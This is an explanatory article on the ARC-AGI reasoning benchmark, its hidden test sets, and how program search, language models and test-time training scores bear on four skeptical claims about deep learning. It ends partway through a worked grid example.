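# The ARC benchmark and the claims of deep learning skeptics, 2019 to 2026

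## The puzzles, the hidden tests and the skeptics' claims

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and already known for the deep learning library Keras, released the first version in November 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few small colored grids before and after some unstated change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The series is now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and has three versions. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, use still grids, while ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the tests and a yearly competition.

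Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large bodies of data, made little headway on ARC for about five years, although people found the puzzles easy. Skeptics of deep learning read this gap as evidence that networks handle only problems close to the ones they trained on. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems of February 2026 scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Later that year, systems also beat ARC-AGI-3 under some test conditions. These results do not by themselves settle whether the skeptics were right, because "networks cannot generalize" combines several claims, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

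### One puzzle, worked through

Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a color, and 0 is the empty background.

```
First demonstration         Second demonstration
0 3 0       0 0 0           6 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  -->  0 0 0           0 0 2  -->  6 0 0
4 0 0       4 3 0           6 0 0       6 0 2

Test input                  Correct output
5 0 1                       0 0 0
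8 0 0                       5 0 0
0 0 0                       8 0 1
```

The rule "move every colored cell to the bottom row" fits the first demonstration but not the second, where the two 6s in the left column end up stacked. A rule that fits both is that colored cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another cell.

The test input adds two small difficulties. Its colors (5, 8 and 1) appear nowhere in the demonstrations, so a rule about particular colors won't work. It also puts two different colors in one column, and the demonstrations don't show which belongs on top, since both of their stacked cells were 6s. Most people won't notice this gap, because they assume that solid things don't fall through one another and so keep the 5 above the 8.

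That last step draws on what Chollet calls core knowledge, the few concepts a solver must already have. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, list objects, basic topology and elementary arithmetic among them, and note that children typically have these concepts before the age of four. The puzzles are designed to require no language or facts about the world. If a puzzle required knowing what a traffic light is, a system trained on more text would score higher without being any better at learning.

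Real ARC-AGI-1 grids can be any size up to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colors. A puzzle usually has about three demonstrations and one test input. The solver gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet's original rules allowed three) and has to choose the size of the output grid as well as its contents. There is no partial credit, so someone who swapped the 5 and the 8 in the puzzle above would get seven of the nine cells right and score zero. A random guess is very unlikely to be right, because even if the solver knew that the answer was a 3 by 3 grid, there would be a billion possible grids.

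Vahdati and colleagues group the static puzzles by the kind of rule they involve: objects, geometric transformations such as reflection, spatial relations such as containment, counting, pattern completion, and combinations of several rules. They consider the combinations the hardest.

ARC scores may understate or overstate a solver's ability to infer rules. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, each grid is a list of rows of integers, and the color assigned to each integer is arbitrary. A language model therefore usually receives the grid as text, in which a column that a person would see at a glance is split across separate rows of digits. Some of a model's failures may come from this format rather than from trouble inferring rules. A right answer, in turn, does not prove that the solver found the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines this problem in ARC-AGI-1, now that scores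 there are near the ceiling, by testing whether a solver can reuse its rule across closely related applications.

### Why some tasks stay hidden

The falling puzzle tests learning only if nobody has prepared the solver for it. If someone posted it online with its answer, the answer might be in a network's training data. A programmer who had seen the puzzle could write a routine that drops colored cells. The foundation therefore publishes some tasks and withholds others.

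| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who meets the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, added in mid-2024 | 120 | Commercial models, through their interfaces |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Entries in the offline competition |

The semi-private set is a compromise, because companies run their strongest models on their own servers and ARC Prize can test those models only by sending the tasks there. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data but concedes that some of it may leak over time. To check for leaks, it compares scores on the public tasks, which anyone can train on, with scores on the semi-private ones. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may be leaking. ARC Prize also guards against leaks by releasing a new version of the test roughly every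 year.

Scores can reveal information about hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) points out that every major ARC-AGI-1 competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and that entrants received roughly 10,000 scores on them. If a team adds a routine for falling objects and its score rises by one point, it learns that a hidden task probably involves falling. One score reveals very little, but thousands could lead researchers to fit their programs to those 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk but do not show how much of any particular score it explains.

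The sets also differ in difficulty. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are easier than its hidden ones, so ARC Prize will verify an outside submission even if its scores on the two sets differ by as much as ten percentage points. For ARC-AGI-2, it allows a difference of only three points. Public and private scores on ARC-AGI-1 are therefore not interchangeable, and a claim that a system "solved ARC" means little unless the reader knows which set the system ran on.

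### Training, adaptation and novelty

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over many examples. Pretraining is the initial round, before the network is given the task at hand. For a language model, it mostly consists of predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed.

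Test-time adaptation covers any work a system does on a new problem after that point. Chollet and colleagues distinguish search from further training. On the falling puzzle, a plain pretrained model, often called a base model, reads the demonstrations and writes out an answer digit by digit. A system that searches might write a short program that drops cells, run it on both demonstrations, and discard it if either output was wrong. Reasoning at length in words before answering also counts as search. A system that trains further would make extra copies of the demonstrations, say with the colors swapped, and update its weights on them before trying the test grid.

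The skeptics mostly criticized networks whose weights and methods stay fixed. Their central worry was about out-of-distribution generalization, meaning success on problems that differ in kind from the training problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University for much of this debate, gives an example in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). The training pairs are binary numbers: 0010 goes to 0010, 1000 to 1000, 1010 to 1010 and 0100 to 0100. Any person concludes that the output copies the input. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, learns the pairs and correctly copies other even numbers such as 1110, but when given the odd number 1111, it typically answers 1110.

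The network handles even numbers but fails on odd ones, which lie outside its training distribution. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the last output digit was 0 in every training example. That digit has its own weights, and nothing in training pushed them toward producing a 1.

The example shows that a network can perform well on familiar cases without learning the rule, but this failure is specific to one design. If a network uses the same weights at every position, whatever it learns about the first digit carries over to the last. Image networks have long done something similar, which is how they recognize a circle in a corner where no circle appeared in training. Marcus attributes the trouble only to "some" architectures.

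It is also unusually clean, because with four binary digits anyone can see where the training data ends. Outsiders can't see this for a model trained on a large share of the internet, and the company that built it may have only a rough idea. The falling puzzle might be a new kind of problem for one model but resemble thousands that another trained on.

### Skill that money can buy

In his 2019 paper, Chollet dealt with this by asking how much novelty a system can handle, and to whom it is new. He described four levels of generalization. At the lowest there is none, as with a tic-tac-toe program that stores the right reply to every position and so never meets one its author left out. Local generalization is handling new instances of a familiar task, as when a classifier trained on many labeled photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has never seen. Broad generalization is handling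 a whole range of related tasks, including situations the builders did not foresee. Chollet's example, borrowed from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization, the highest level, is handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples were people and possibly some other animals. He placed the AI of 2019 at the local level.

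A chess program constantly encounters positions that are new to it, but its programmer knew chess and may have built that knowledge in. Chollet proposed a stricter standard for novelty, developer-aware generalization, under which a situation counts as new only if neither the system nor its developers had encountered it. The private ARC tasks are an attempt to enforce that standard.

The standard rests on the argument that a score on a fixed task does not show which system is the better learner. Skill at any such task rises with built-in knowledge and practice, and developers can supply as much of either as they can afford. Two systems with the same score may therefore have had very different amounts of help. ARC Prize says that with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" skill, which masks the system's own power to generalize.

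DeepMind, Google's AI company, had trained a system that matched or beat human experts on a large sample of Atari video games. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) reported what happened when researchers at the company Vicarious slightly changed one of those games, Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A more efficient successor to DeepMind's system failed when they moved the paddle to a different height, and also when they put a wall in the middle of the screen. The original high scores were genuine, but they came from practice on one exact layout, which readers could not have known from the score table.

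Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it started with, and he wrote this definition as a formula. ARC applies a rough version of it. The puzzles need no built-in knowledge beyond core knowledge, and each offers only a handful of demonstrations, which limits practice. *PotARCin* explains that the demonstrations serve as the experience and the rule is the skill to be learned from them.

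If money can always buy a high score, though, a skeptic can dismiss any success, including success on ARC. The objection has some basis, since the foundation's own paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could do it by having a model generate ARC-style puzzles, checking its solutions automatically, training on the ones that pass, and repeating until the training set contains millions of examples. But an objection that can be raised whatever the result is not evidence for anything. The skeptics' claims are worth testing only if one can say beforehand which result would count against each.

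### Four claims, and what would count against each

Doubts of this kind are older than deep learning. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's list of objections to the survey that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made in an earlier round of the same dispute. Marcus, Chollet and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute are the critics who matter most for ARC. They wrote essays and reviews, not test protocols, and none of them divided the case as follows. The sorting is editorial, and its only use is to match claims to results:

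- The scaling claim: larger pretrained networks will not, by size alone, solve new kinds of problem.
- The architecture claim: solving new kinds of problem needs something other than deep learning, such as symbolic program search.
- The coverage claim: networks succeed only where their training data densely covers the type of problem.
- The efficiency claim: machines need far more experience or computation than people to learn the same skill.

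Marcus stated the scaling claim most directly. In 2020 he described the field's "business as usual" as gathering larger training sets and using larger clusters of chips. He granted that this had some value but wrote that "a more fundamental rethink is required." His examples came from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Such examples are weak evidence for a claim about scaling, because a larger model may get them right, and later models do such sums easily. Chollet's version is harder to refute with a larger model. In a 2017 remark that Marcus used as an epigraph, he said only that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" in the fields where it had done best, such as vision and speech. His 2019 argument about skill gained from training data goes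 further, since it implies that more data mainly improves skill at whatever the data covers.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, held the opposing view. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective." He argued that researchers who built human knowledge into their systems repeatedly lost to those who used more computing power. Marcus quoted the essay at length and replied that Sutton's examples (games, object recognition, speech) are closed domains, whereas common sense is open-ended.

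ARC sits between the two. Its grids and colors are as closed as a chessboard, but the supply of possible rules has no obvious limit. That makes it a fair small-scale test of the disagreement. Other optimists promised less than Sutton did. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, suggested in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person under a second. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so AI's early failures on it did not contradict Ng.

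A base model would count against the skeptics' scaling claim if it reached human scores on hidden puzzles because it was bigger, with no search, no long reasoning and no further training on the puzzle. A high score from a model that reasons at length would not count against the claim. It would, however, be consistent with Sutton's essay, which named both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation. The same result can therefore support Sutton's view without refuting the scaling claim, because the two were never exact opposites.

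The architecture claim is mainly Marcus's. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be kept but "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. By 2020 his claim was stronger and more specific. He wrote that systems that do not represent and reason over structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2." His reason goes back to the binary number example, in which a person who grasps that "the output copies the input" has a rule with a variable, like x in algebra, that can stand for anything. Symbolic programs have such variables built in, but Marcus doubted that networks would reliably acquire them from examples.

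Chollet's support for the architecture claim is less clear. His 2019 paper sketched an ARC solver that would search through programs in a purpose-built language, which seems to fit the claim. But ARC Prize's guide credits him with a combined approach, in which a deep learning model guides the program search. He also wrote a popular deep learning library, so he was unlikely to call for abandoning deep learning. On the available evidence, Mitchell should not count as a supporter of the claim. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) reviewed the advantages and limitations of deep learning, symbolic methods and program induction.

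A network that solved hidden puzzles with no hand-built symbolic machinery around it would count against the architecture claim, but it is hard to decide what counts as symbolic. Chollet and colleagues suggest in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model's written chain of reasoning can be seen as a program in natural language. If that makes a reasoning model a hybrid, almost nothing could refute the claim. The claim remains meaningful only if "something other than deep learning" means a component that people designed and attached, such as a search procedure over a fixed set of grid operations. A network that learns in training to write out steps and check them is still using deep learning, whatever form the steps take.

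The coverage claim has the widest support of the four. Marcus wrote in 2018 that for a network to generalize well, "the test data must be similar to the training data", so that new answers fall between known ones. He called this interpolation, in contrast to extrapolation, which goes beyond the known examples. Chollet's 2019 paper described AI systems as "unable to make sense of situations that deviate slightly from their training data." This is where Mitchell's view comes closest to theirs. She named abstraction and analogy as the abilities that let people "robustly adapt their knowledge to new domains". Her work on such puzzles connects with *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which groups ARC-style tasks by concept so that a solver has to apply the same idea in varied settings. But she was describing what general intelligence requires more than predicting that networks could never supply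 it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and not a skeptic, made much the same point in 2019, writing with colleagues that current methods "seem weak" when they must generalize beyond the training distribution. He proposed broadening deep learning with techniques for extracting causes and reusable modules from data. Marcus sympathized but doubted that this would be enough. One can therefore accept the coverage claim as a description of the networks of 2019 and still reject the architecture claim.

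Success on a type of problem that was demonstrably missing from the training data would count against the coverage claim. This absence is hard to demonstrate because the training set may contain many tasks similar to the hidden ones, and commercial developers rarely disclose what their training sets contain. The best evidence would therefore come from small networks whose whole training set is known, or from new puzzles deliberately designed to differ from everything public. *ARC-AGI-3* also makes a weaker claim than Marcus did in 2018. It accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data, but says they still need enough knowledge of the domain and a way to check their answers. A result that refutes Marcus's version may therefore not refute the newer one.

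The efficiency claim began as the first of Marcus's ten challenges in 2018, "Deep learning thus far is data hungry." He illustrated it with an invented word, "schmister," meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. People who read that definition once can immediately say whether they have any schmisters. Marcus also cited his own experiments, in which seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract pattern from two minutes of unlabeled examples. Deep learning, by contrast, worked best with "thousands, millions or even billions" of examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, had a related worry that image networks might need exponentially more data or more feature detectors to cope with new viewpoints. Efficiency was central for Chollet because he had defined intelligence by it.

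Marcus put the words "thus far" into most of the ten headings, so those headings describe the networks of 2018 and do not prove anything about networks in general. Progress since then does not show that he was wrong about 2018, but it does bear on stronger forecasts, such as the 2020 one that used the word "forever".

What would refute the efficiency claim depends on what one counts. If one counts only examples of the new puzzle, any machine that matches human scores has matched human efficiency, because people and machines get the same three demonstrations. If one counts computation, the cost of each answer also matters, and a machine that needs thousands of dollars of computation for a puzzle a person solves in half a minute has not caught up. If one counts everything the system ever learned from, one has to compare a language model's pretraining with a human childhood, and perhaps with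 evolution too, and there is no agreed way to do that. ARC provides little evidence about this last version. ARC Prize caps the cost of running a system in an official test at $10,000, but its rules for outside submissions don't limit the computing power or money spent on pretraining the models they use.

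## Program search and plain language models, 2020 to mid-2024

In 2020 the data science platform Kaggle ran a three-month contest on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with $20,000 in prizes. It drew 913 teams, and Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, won by solving about 20% of the puzzles. Wind's program was the first to make real headway on the benchmark. It searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations and used no neural network. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this approach remained dominant among ARC solvers for the next three years.

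The scores from this period were a large part of the skeptics' case for about four years, but later systems nearly solved ARC-AGI-1.

### How the winning program worked

Wind wrote 42 functions, each of which turns one grid into another, for instance by cropping it or by filling in the inside of a shape. Some functions have several variants (the one that erases a color has ten, one per color), so the library holds 142 operations in all. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how the program uses them:

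1. It converts the puzzle's colors to a standard numbering and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It applies every operation to all the input grids at once, including the test input, and stores the results. It then applies the operations to those results, and so on, up to four steps deep.
3. When two sequences produce the same grids, it keeps one copy. Turning a grid upside down twice leads back to the start, so the program explores that branch no further.
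4. It looks for a stored result that matches the output of every demonstration. A match needs no further work, because the same sequence has already transformed the test input.
5. If nothing matches exactly, it lays several stored grids over one another as transparent layers, each time picking the one that best accounts for the cells still unexplained.
6. It ranks the candidates, preferring simple ones, and submits the top three.

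In the falling puzzle from the previous section, an operation that moves every colored cell to the bottom row matches the first demonstration but not the second, so the program rejects it. If the library has an operation that lets cells fall and pile up, the search ends after one step. If it doesn't, the program has to combine other operations to produce the same effect, and four steps may not be enough.

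Why stop at four? With *n* operations and *k* steps there are *n* to the power *k* possible sequences:

| Steps | 142 operations | 284 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 284 |
| 2 | 20,164 | 80,656 |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 22.9 million |
| 4 | 407 million | 6.5 billion |
| 5 | 58 billion | 1.8 trillion |

Doubling the library multiplies the four-step search by 16, and a fifth step multiplies it by 142. A designer must therefore choose between a small library that leaves many rules out of reach and a large one that the computer can't search in time. Removing duplicates shrinks the search a good deal, and Wind's program stored at most about 10 million results per puzzle. Wind also allowed only operations that take a single grid. With operations that combine two grids, the program would have had to consider pairs of stored results, and 10 million results make about 50 trillion pairs. The layering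 in step 5 restores some of the ability to combine grids, and it takes little computation because it happens after the search.

More computing power does not eliminate false matches, where a sequence fits the demonstrations but gives the wrong answer on the test. In the falling puzzle, a rule that stacks each column's cells in reverse order fits both demonstrations but swaps the 5 and the 8 on the test input.

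Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, reran Wind's program on 160 public puzzles about objects. It matched all the demonstrations on 79 puzzles but solved only 64, and their breakdown by puzzle type implies that it failed at least 20 of the puzzles it had matched. Their own program, which converted each grid into a graph of objects and searched over operations on those graphs, matched 63 puzzles and solved 57. On the puzzles it solved, it examined about 7,500 candidates on average, against 2.2 million for Wind's program. The graph representation therefore cut the search by a factor of about 300 but did not raise the score.

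### What a score of 20% measured

Much of the knowledge in Wind's program came from studying the public puzzles. Xu and colleagues report that Wind solved 200 of them by hand before writing the library, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee say that 100 of these were from the harder public evaluation set. Wind also spent time guessing which ideas the hidden puzzles might use, according to *Formal Fields* (2020). When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee reran the program, it solved 209 of the 400 public training puzzles and 160 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. It had scored 20.6% on the private set. The private puzzles are harder, but Wind had also designed the library around the public ones, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the lower private score.

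By Chollet's developer-aware standard, then, a person had done most of the abstraction before the program ran on any hidden puzzle. Wind seems to have agreed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* quotes Wind as saying, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

Entries with different libraries solved different puzzles, and combining the top two gave about 31% on the private set. The organizers later pooled all the 2020 entries and found that at least one entry had solved each of 49% of the private puzzles, mostly through brute-force search. Nobody could have submitted that pool as a solver, because with only three guesses per test input it would have needed a way to choose the right entry for each puzzle. But the result showed that about half of the puzzles had rules short enough for at least one entry's search to find, and a larger library or a faster computer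 might have solved more. This was awkward for the skeptics, because if brute force could solve half of the private set, a score of up to about 50% was poor evidence of general reasoning for any solver.

Lab42, a Swiss AI organization, ran two further contests, the ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. In April 2023 the record score was still 31%, held by a combination of the two Kaggle winners. Later that year a team called MindsAI reached 34%, using a network that continued training on each new puzzle.

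Attempts to combine networks with program search did worse than plain search in these years. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system in which a neural network suggests which operations to try first. The network nearly doubled the number of training puzzles the system could solve in a given time, which gives some support to the combined approach Chollet favored. Even so, with 77 hand-written operations and 3.1 billion programs tried, the system solved only 70 of the public training puzzles and 18 of the evaluation puzzles. Hand-written symbolic search did much better than any system that learned, as one would expect from the architecture claim, but it relied on a person to supply the ideas.

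### Asking language models directly

The natural test of the scaling claim is to give a language model the puzzle as text and ask for the output grid. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee did this with models of several sizes, including GPT-4, from 2023, and two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The table shows how many of the 400 public puzzles in each set the models solved with one attempt and with three. The extra attempts used transposed and rotated copies of the puzzle. LLaMA is a family of models from Meta.

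| Model | Parameters | Training set, one / three attempts | Evaluation set, one / three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 2 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 1 / 8 | 2 / 2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 7 / 13 | 0 / 1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 18 / 37 | 5 / 13 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 59 / 85 | 15 / 32 |

Larger models did better, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee thought the trend would probably continue. One LLaMA model solved 1 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, and another ten times larger solved 13. GPT-4 solved 8% of the set, but Wind's program had already solved 40%. In 2024 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o, by direct prompting, and it scored 9% on the public evaluation set and 5% on the semi-private set.

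This is the best evidence for the scaling claim from these years, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also attempted only puzzles that fit into 2,048 tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads) and counted the larger ones as failures. They thought this had little effect on the scores, because the models did very badly on large grids anyway.

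ARC puzzles also mix many ideas, so an overall score doesn't show whether a model has grasped any one of them. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Mitchell designed ConceptARC to test concepts separately. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 test inputs. A solver might get one "inside" puzzle right through a shortcut, but is unlikely to solve 30 varied inputs that way. The researchers made the puzzles easier than Chollet's because very hard ones hide the differences between weak solvers.

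They tested 415 people online, along with GPT-4 and the top two programs from the Kaggle contest, and allowed everyone three attempts per input. Averaged over the 16 concepts, the results were:

| Solver | Average | Worst concept | Best concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| Wind's program | 51% | 23% | 77% |
| Second-placed program | 28% | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% | 33% |

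Wind's program matched or beat GPT-4 on every concept. Many of people's mistakes were near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original, while the programs' wrong answers often had no visible relation to the concept. The human average is slightly high because the study excluded 67 people who failed very simple puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. It describes adults who were paying attention, which seems the right comparison for a question about ability.

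GPT-4 was tested less fairly. It had received a short prompt without a worked example, and it had read digits while people looked at colored pictures. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tried to fix both problems in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. They gave GPT-4 more detailed instructions with a solved example, and showed the simplest puzzles as images to GPT-4V, a version that accepts pictures. GPT-4V did substantially worse than the text-only model, and they concluded that neither version had robust abstraction abilities at a humanlike level.

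### Puzzles as strings of digits

These models probably did poorly with images because they were bad at seeing, so the result is weak evidence that the format was not the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found in 2024 that GPT-4o could not read the colors of individual cells from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was already "quite bad" at 8 by 8. ARC grids go up to 30 by 30, so a model could miss details that a person would see in the same picture.

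Text has a different drawback, because it splits every column across separate rows of digits. GPT-4's tokenization made this worse. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found no way to make each cell a single token for the OpenAI chat models, so the model could receive several neighboring cells as one token.

Most models solved about twice as many puzzles with the transposed copies, which turned columns into rows. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the format, because the models also had three attempts with the copies and only one without them. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) tested the format more directly, on 50 of the easiest puzzles. GPT-4 solved 13 when it received rows of digits and 23 when a separate program first picked out the objects and described them.

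So the encoding accounted for a sizable part of the failure, and the raw score of 8% understated what GPT-4 could infer. But the encoding can't have accounted for all of it. Picking out the objects is often half the work of solving an ARC puzzle, so the separate program did part of the task, and GPT-4 still failed on more than half of an easy selection of puzzles. Greenblatt, who thought better of these models than the skeptics did, expected that a smart person with only the text and enough time would substantially outperform GPT-4o.

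This evidence did not settle the scaling claim. The low scores did not show that larger models would also score low, since a larger model might learn to read grids better. But no base model produced in this period came near human scores in any format.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In June 2024, a few days after Chollet and Knoop announced a new contest with over $1 million in prizes, Greenblatt (2024) published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His method asked the model to write a Python program for the rule instead of giving the output grid directly. Running the program on the demonstrations shows whether it fits them, so a program that fails wastes only the time taken to write and run it.

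The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. It showed the puzzle as images and in several text forms, including lists of the separate colored shapes and of the cells that changed between input and output. It also included Greenblatt's hand-written examples of how to reason from a puzzle to a program. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 whose outputs came closest to the demonstrations, showed the model what each had got wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. Finally, the software ran the programs that fit all the demonstrations on the test input and submitted the three most common output grids.

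With three guesses, this approach solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with a standard error of five percentage points. It solved 48% with two guesses.

Greenblatt also measured what each part contributed. Without corrections, each doubling of the number of programs per puzzle added about three percentage points. The best prompt solved 30% of puzzles with 1,024 programs and 34% with 2,048, and a mixture of prompts solved 37% with about 5,000. Showing the model its own errors and having it correct them then raised the score to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% with new programs alone would have taken about 100,000 per puzzle.

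The prompt also affected the score. With a plain text grid and 1,024 programs, the score was 25%, five points below the best prompt. Each doubling of the number of programs added only three points, so closing that gap through sampling alone would take many more programs. Greenblatt estimated that the plain version would need about 43,000 to reach 37%. Some of the difference between the prompts came from better worked examples, so it does not measure the effect of the encoding alone.

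Greenblatt at first mistakenly presented the 50% as a record, well above the previous best of 34%. The 34% came from the private set, and commenters pointed out that the same MindsAI system scored about as well as Greenblatt's on the public set. Greenblatt accepted the correction. GPT-4o might also have seen the public puzzles in training, but leaked public answers can't explain much of the 43% that a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored on the semi-private set.

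On the same semi-private set, GPT-4o had scored 5% when asked for the grid directly. Its weights were identical in both tests, so the low scores from direct prompting reflected what the model could do in one unaided pass and missed a good deal of its usable ability.

Knoop drew a much stronger conclusion that year. In a post for ARC Prize more than three months into the new contest, Knoop treated the unclaimed main prize as fairly strong evidence that AI was missing something "maybe as fundamental as deep learning itself." But entries had to run offline within 12 hours, which excluded GPT-4o and the other leading commercial models. The results reflected what teams achieved under those limits, so they were weak evidence of what deep learning lacked.

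### Who found the rule?

Greenblatt thought the result contradicted Chollet, who had said that language models were "not really synthesizing new programs on the fly". Greenblatt argued that scoring 50% on these puzzles surely takes at least a little learning from the demonstrations. Choosing among a few thousand finished programs is too crude to count as that learning, because a few thousand random Python programs would include none worth choosing. So GPT-4o must have done some of the learning itself as it read the demonstrations. Greenblatt added that the model learned far less competently than people do, which is why the method needed thousands of tries.

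The first step is weak, since the 2020 contest had shown that brute force could solve about half of the private puzzles without learning anything from them. Greenblatt replied that those searches used libraries made for ARC. That seems right: GPT-4o wrote in a general programming language, and nobody had given it a list of 142 useful operations. But it had been trained on a lot of code, and perhaps on the public puzzles, so the result doesn't show how far any of these rules were from its training data. Mainly for that reason, it doesn't refute the coverage claim.

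Mitchell raised a different objection in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, a post from the same summer, writing that the method violated the spirit of the test and that it was not clear that it did any abstraction at all. Mitchell argued that "the better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," and drew a comparison with chess, where computers look ahead through enormous numbers of moves while strong players recognize the kind of position in front of them.

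Following that remark, abstraction can be roughly measured by how few candidates a solver needs to try. Wind's program examined about 2.2 million candidates for each object puzzle it solved. GPT-4o needed about 8,000 programs, and people need a handful of ideas. The ratios mean little because the kinds of candidates and the puzzle sets differ, but the order is still informative. By Mitchell's standard, GPT-4o supplied some abstraction, though far less than a person would.

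A separate argument about the architecture claim continued in the comments under Greenblatt's post. One reader quoted Chollet as saying that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously "neurosymbolic", a hybrid of neural network and symbolic program. Another objected that if any use of an interpreter counts, the claim that hybrids are necessary has little content. A third replied that the claim would still be false if a model scored highly just by reading the puzzle and returning the grid, a fair test that GPT-4o had failed.

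People designed the loop in Greenblatt's system that ran the programs and threw out the bad ones, so the system does not refute the architecture claim. It is stronger evidence against the reason Marcus gave for that claim, which was that networks would not reliably acquire rules with variables from examples. A Python program that works on any grid is such a rule. In 2020 Wind had to write the building blocks by hand, and four years later a network was writing whole rules from three demonstrations. It did not do so reliably, however, and most of what remained of Marcus's objection was about reliability.

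## Training a network on each puzzle at test time

The team MindsAI trained its network further on each puzzle's demonstrations before solving that puzzle, a step missing from Greenblatt's method, which left GPT-4o's weights unchanged while it wrote thousands of programs. This extra step, called test-time training, produced the best scores of the 2024 contest. Vahdati and colleagues give 55.5% on the private set for MindsAI and 53.5% for the ARChitects, who had the best open-source system. The record before that contest was about a third. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, by MindsAI members Cole and Osman (2025), reports 58% for the team's final version.

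Test-time training uses a network, transformed copies of the puzzle and the ordinary training procedure. It matters for the architecture claim because it doesn't need a library of grid operations like Wind's or a program-running loop like Greenblatt's.

### From three demonstrations to 240 exercises

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe the method step by step. They used Llama language models, which they had first trained further on synthetic puzzles. For each new puzzle, the procedure is:

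1. Hold out one demonstration. The network sees the others as worked examples and has to produce the held-out output. A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three such exercises.
2. Make copies of each exercise, applying the same rotation, reflection or color swap to every grid in the copy.
3. Train the network on all the copies.
4. Give the trained network several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and undo each transformation on its answer.
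5. Let the answers vote, and submit the two most common.

The network then drops what it has learned and starts afresh on the next puzzle.

Here is step 2 applied to the second demonstration of the falling puzzle, with a quarter turn clockwise, 6 recolored as 1, and 2 recolored as 7:

```
Original                    Turned and recolored
6 0 0       0 0 0           1 0 1       1 1 0
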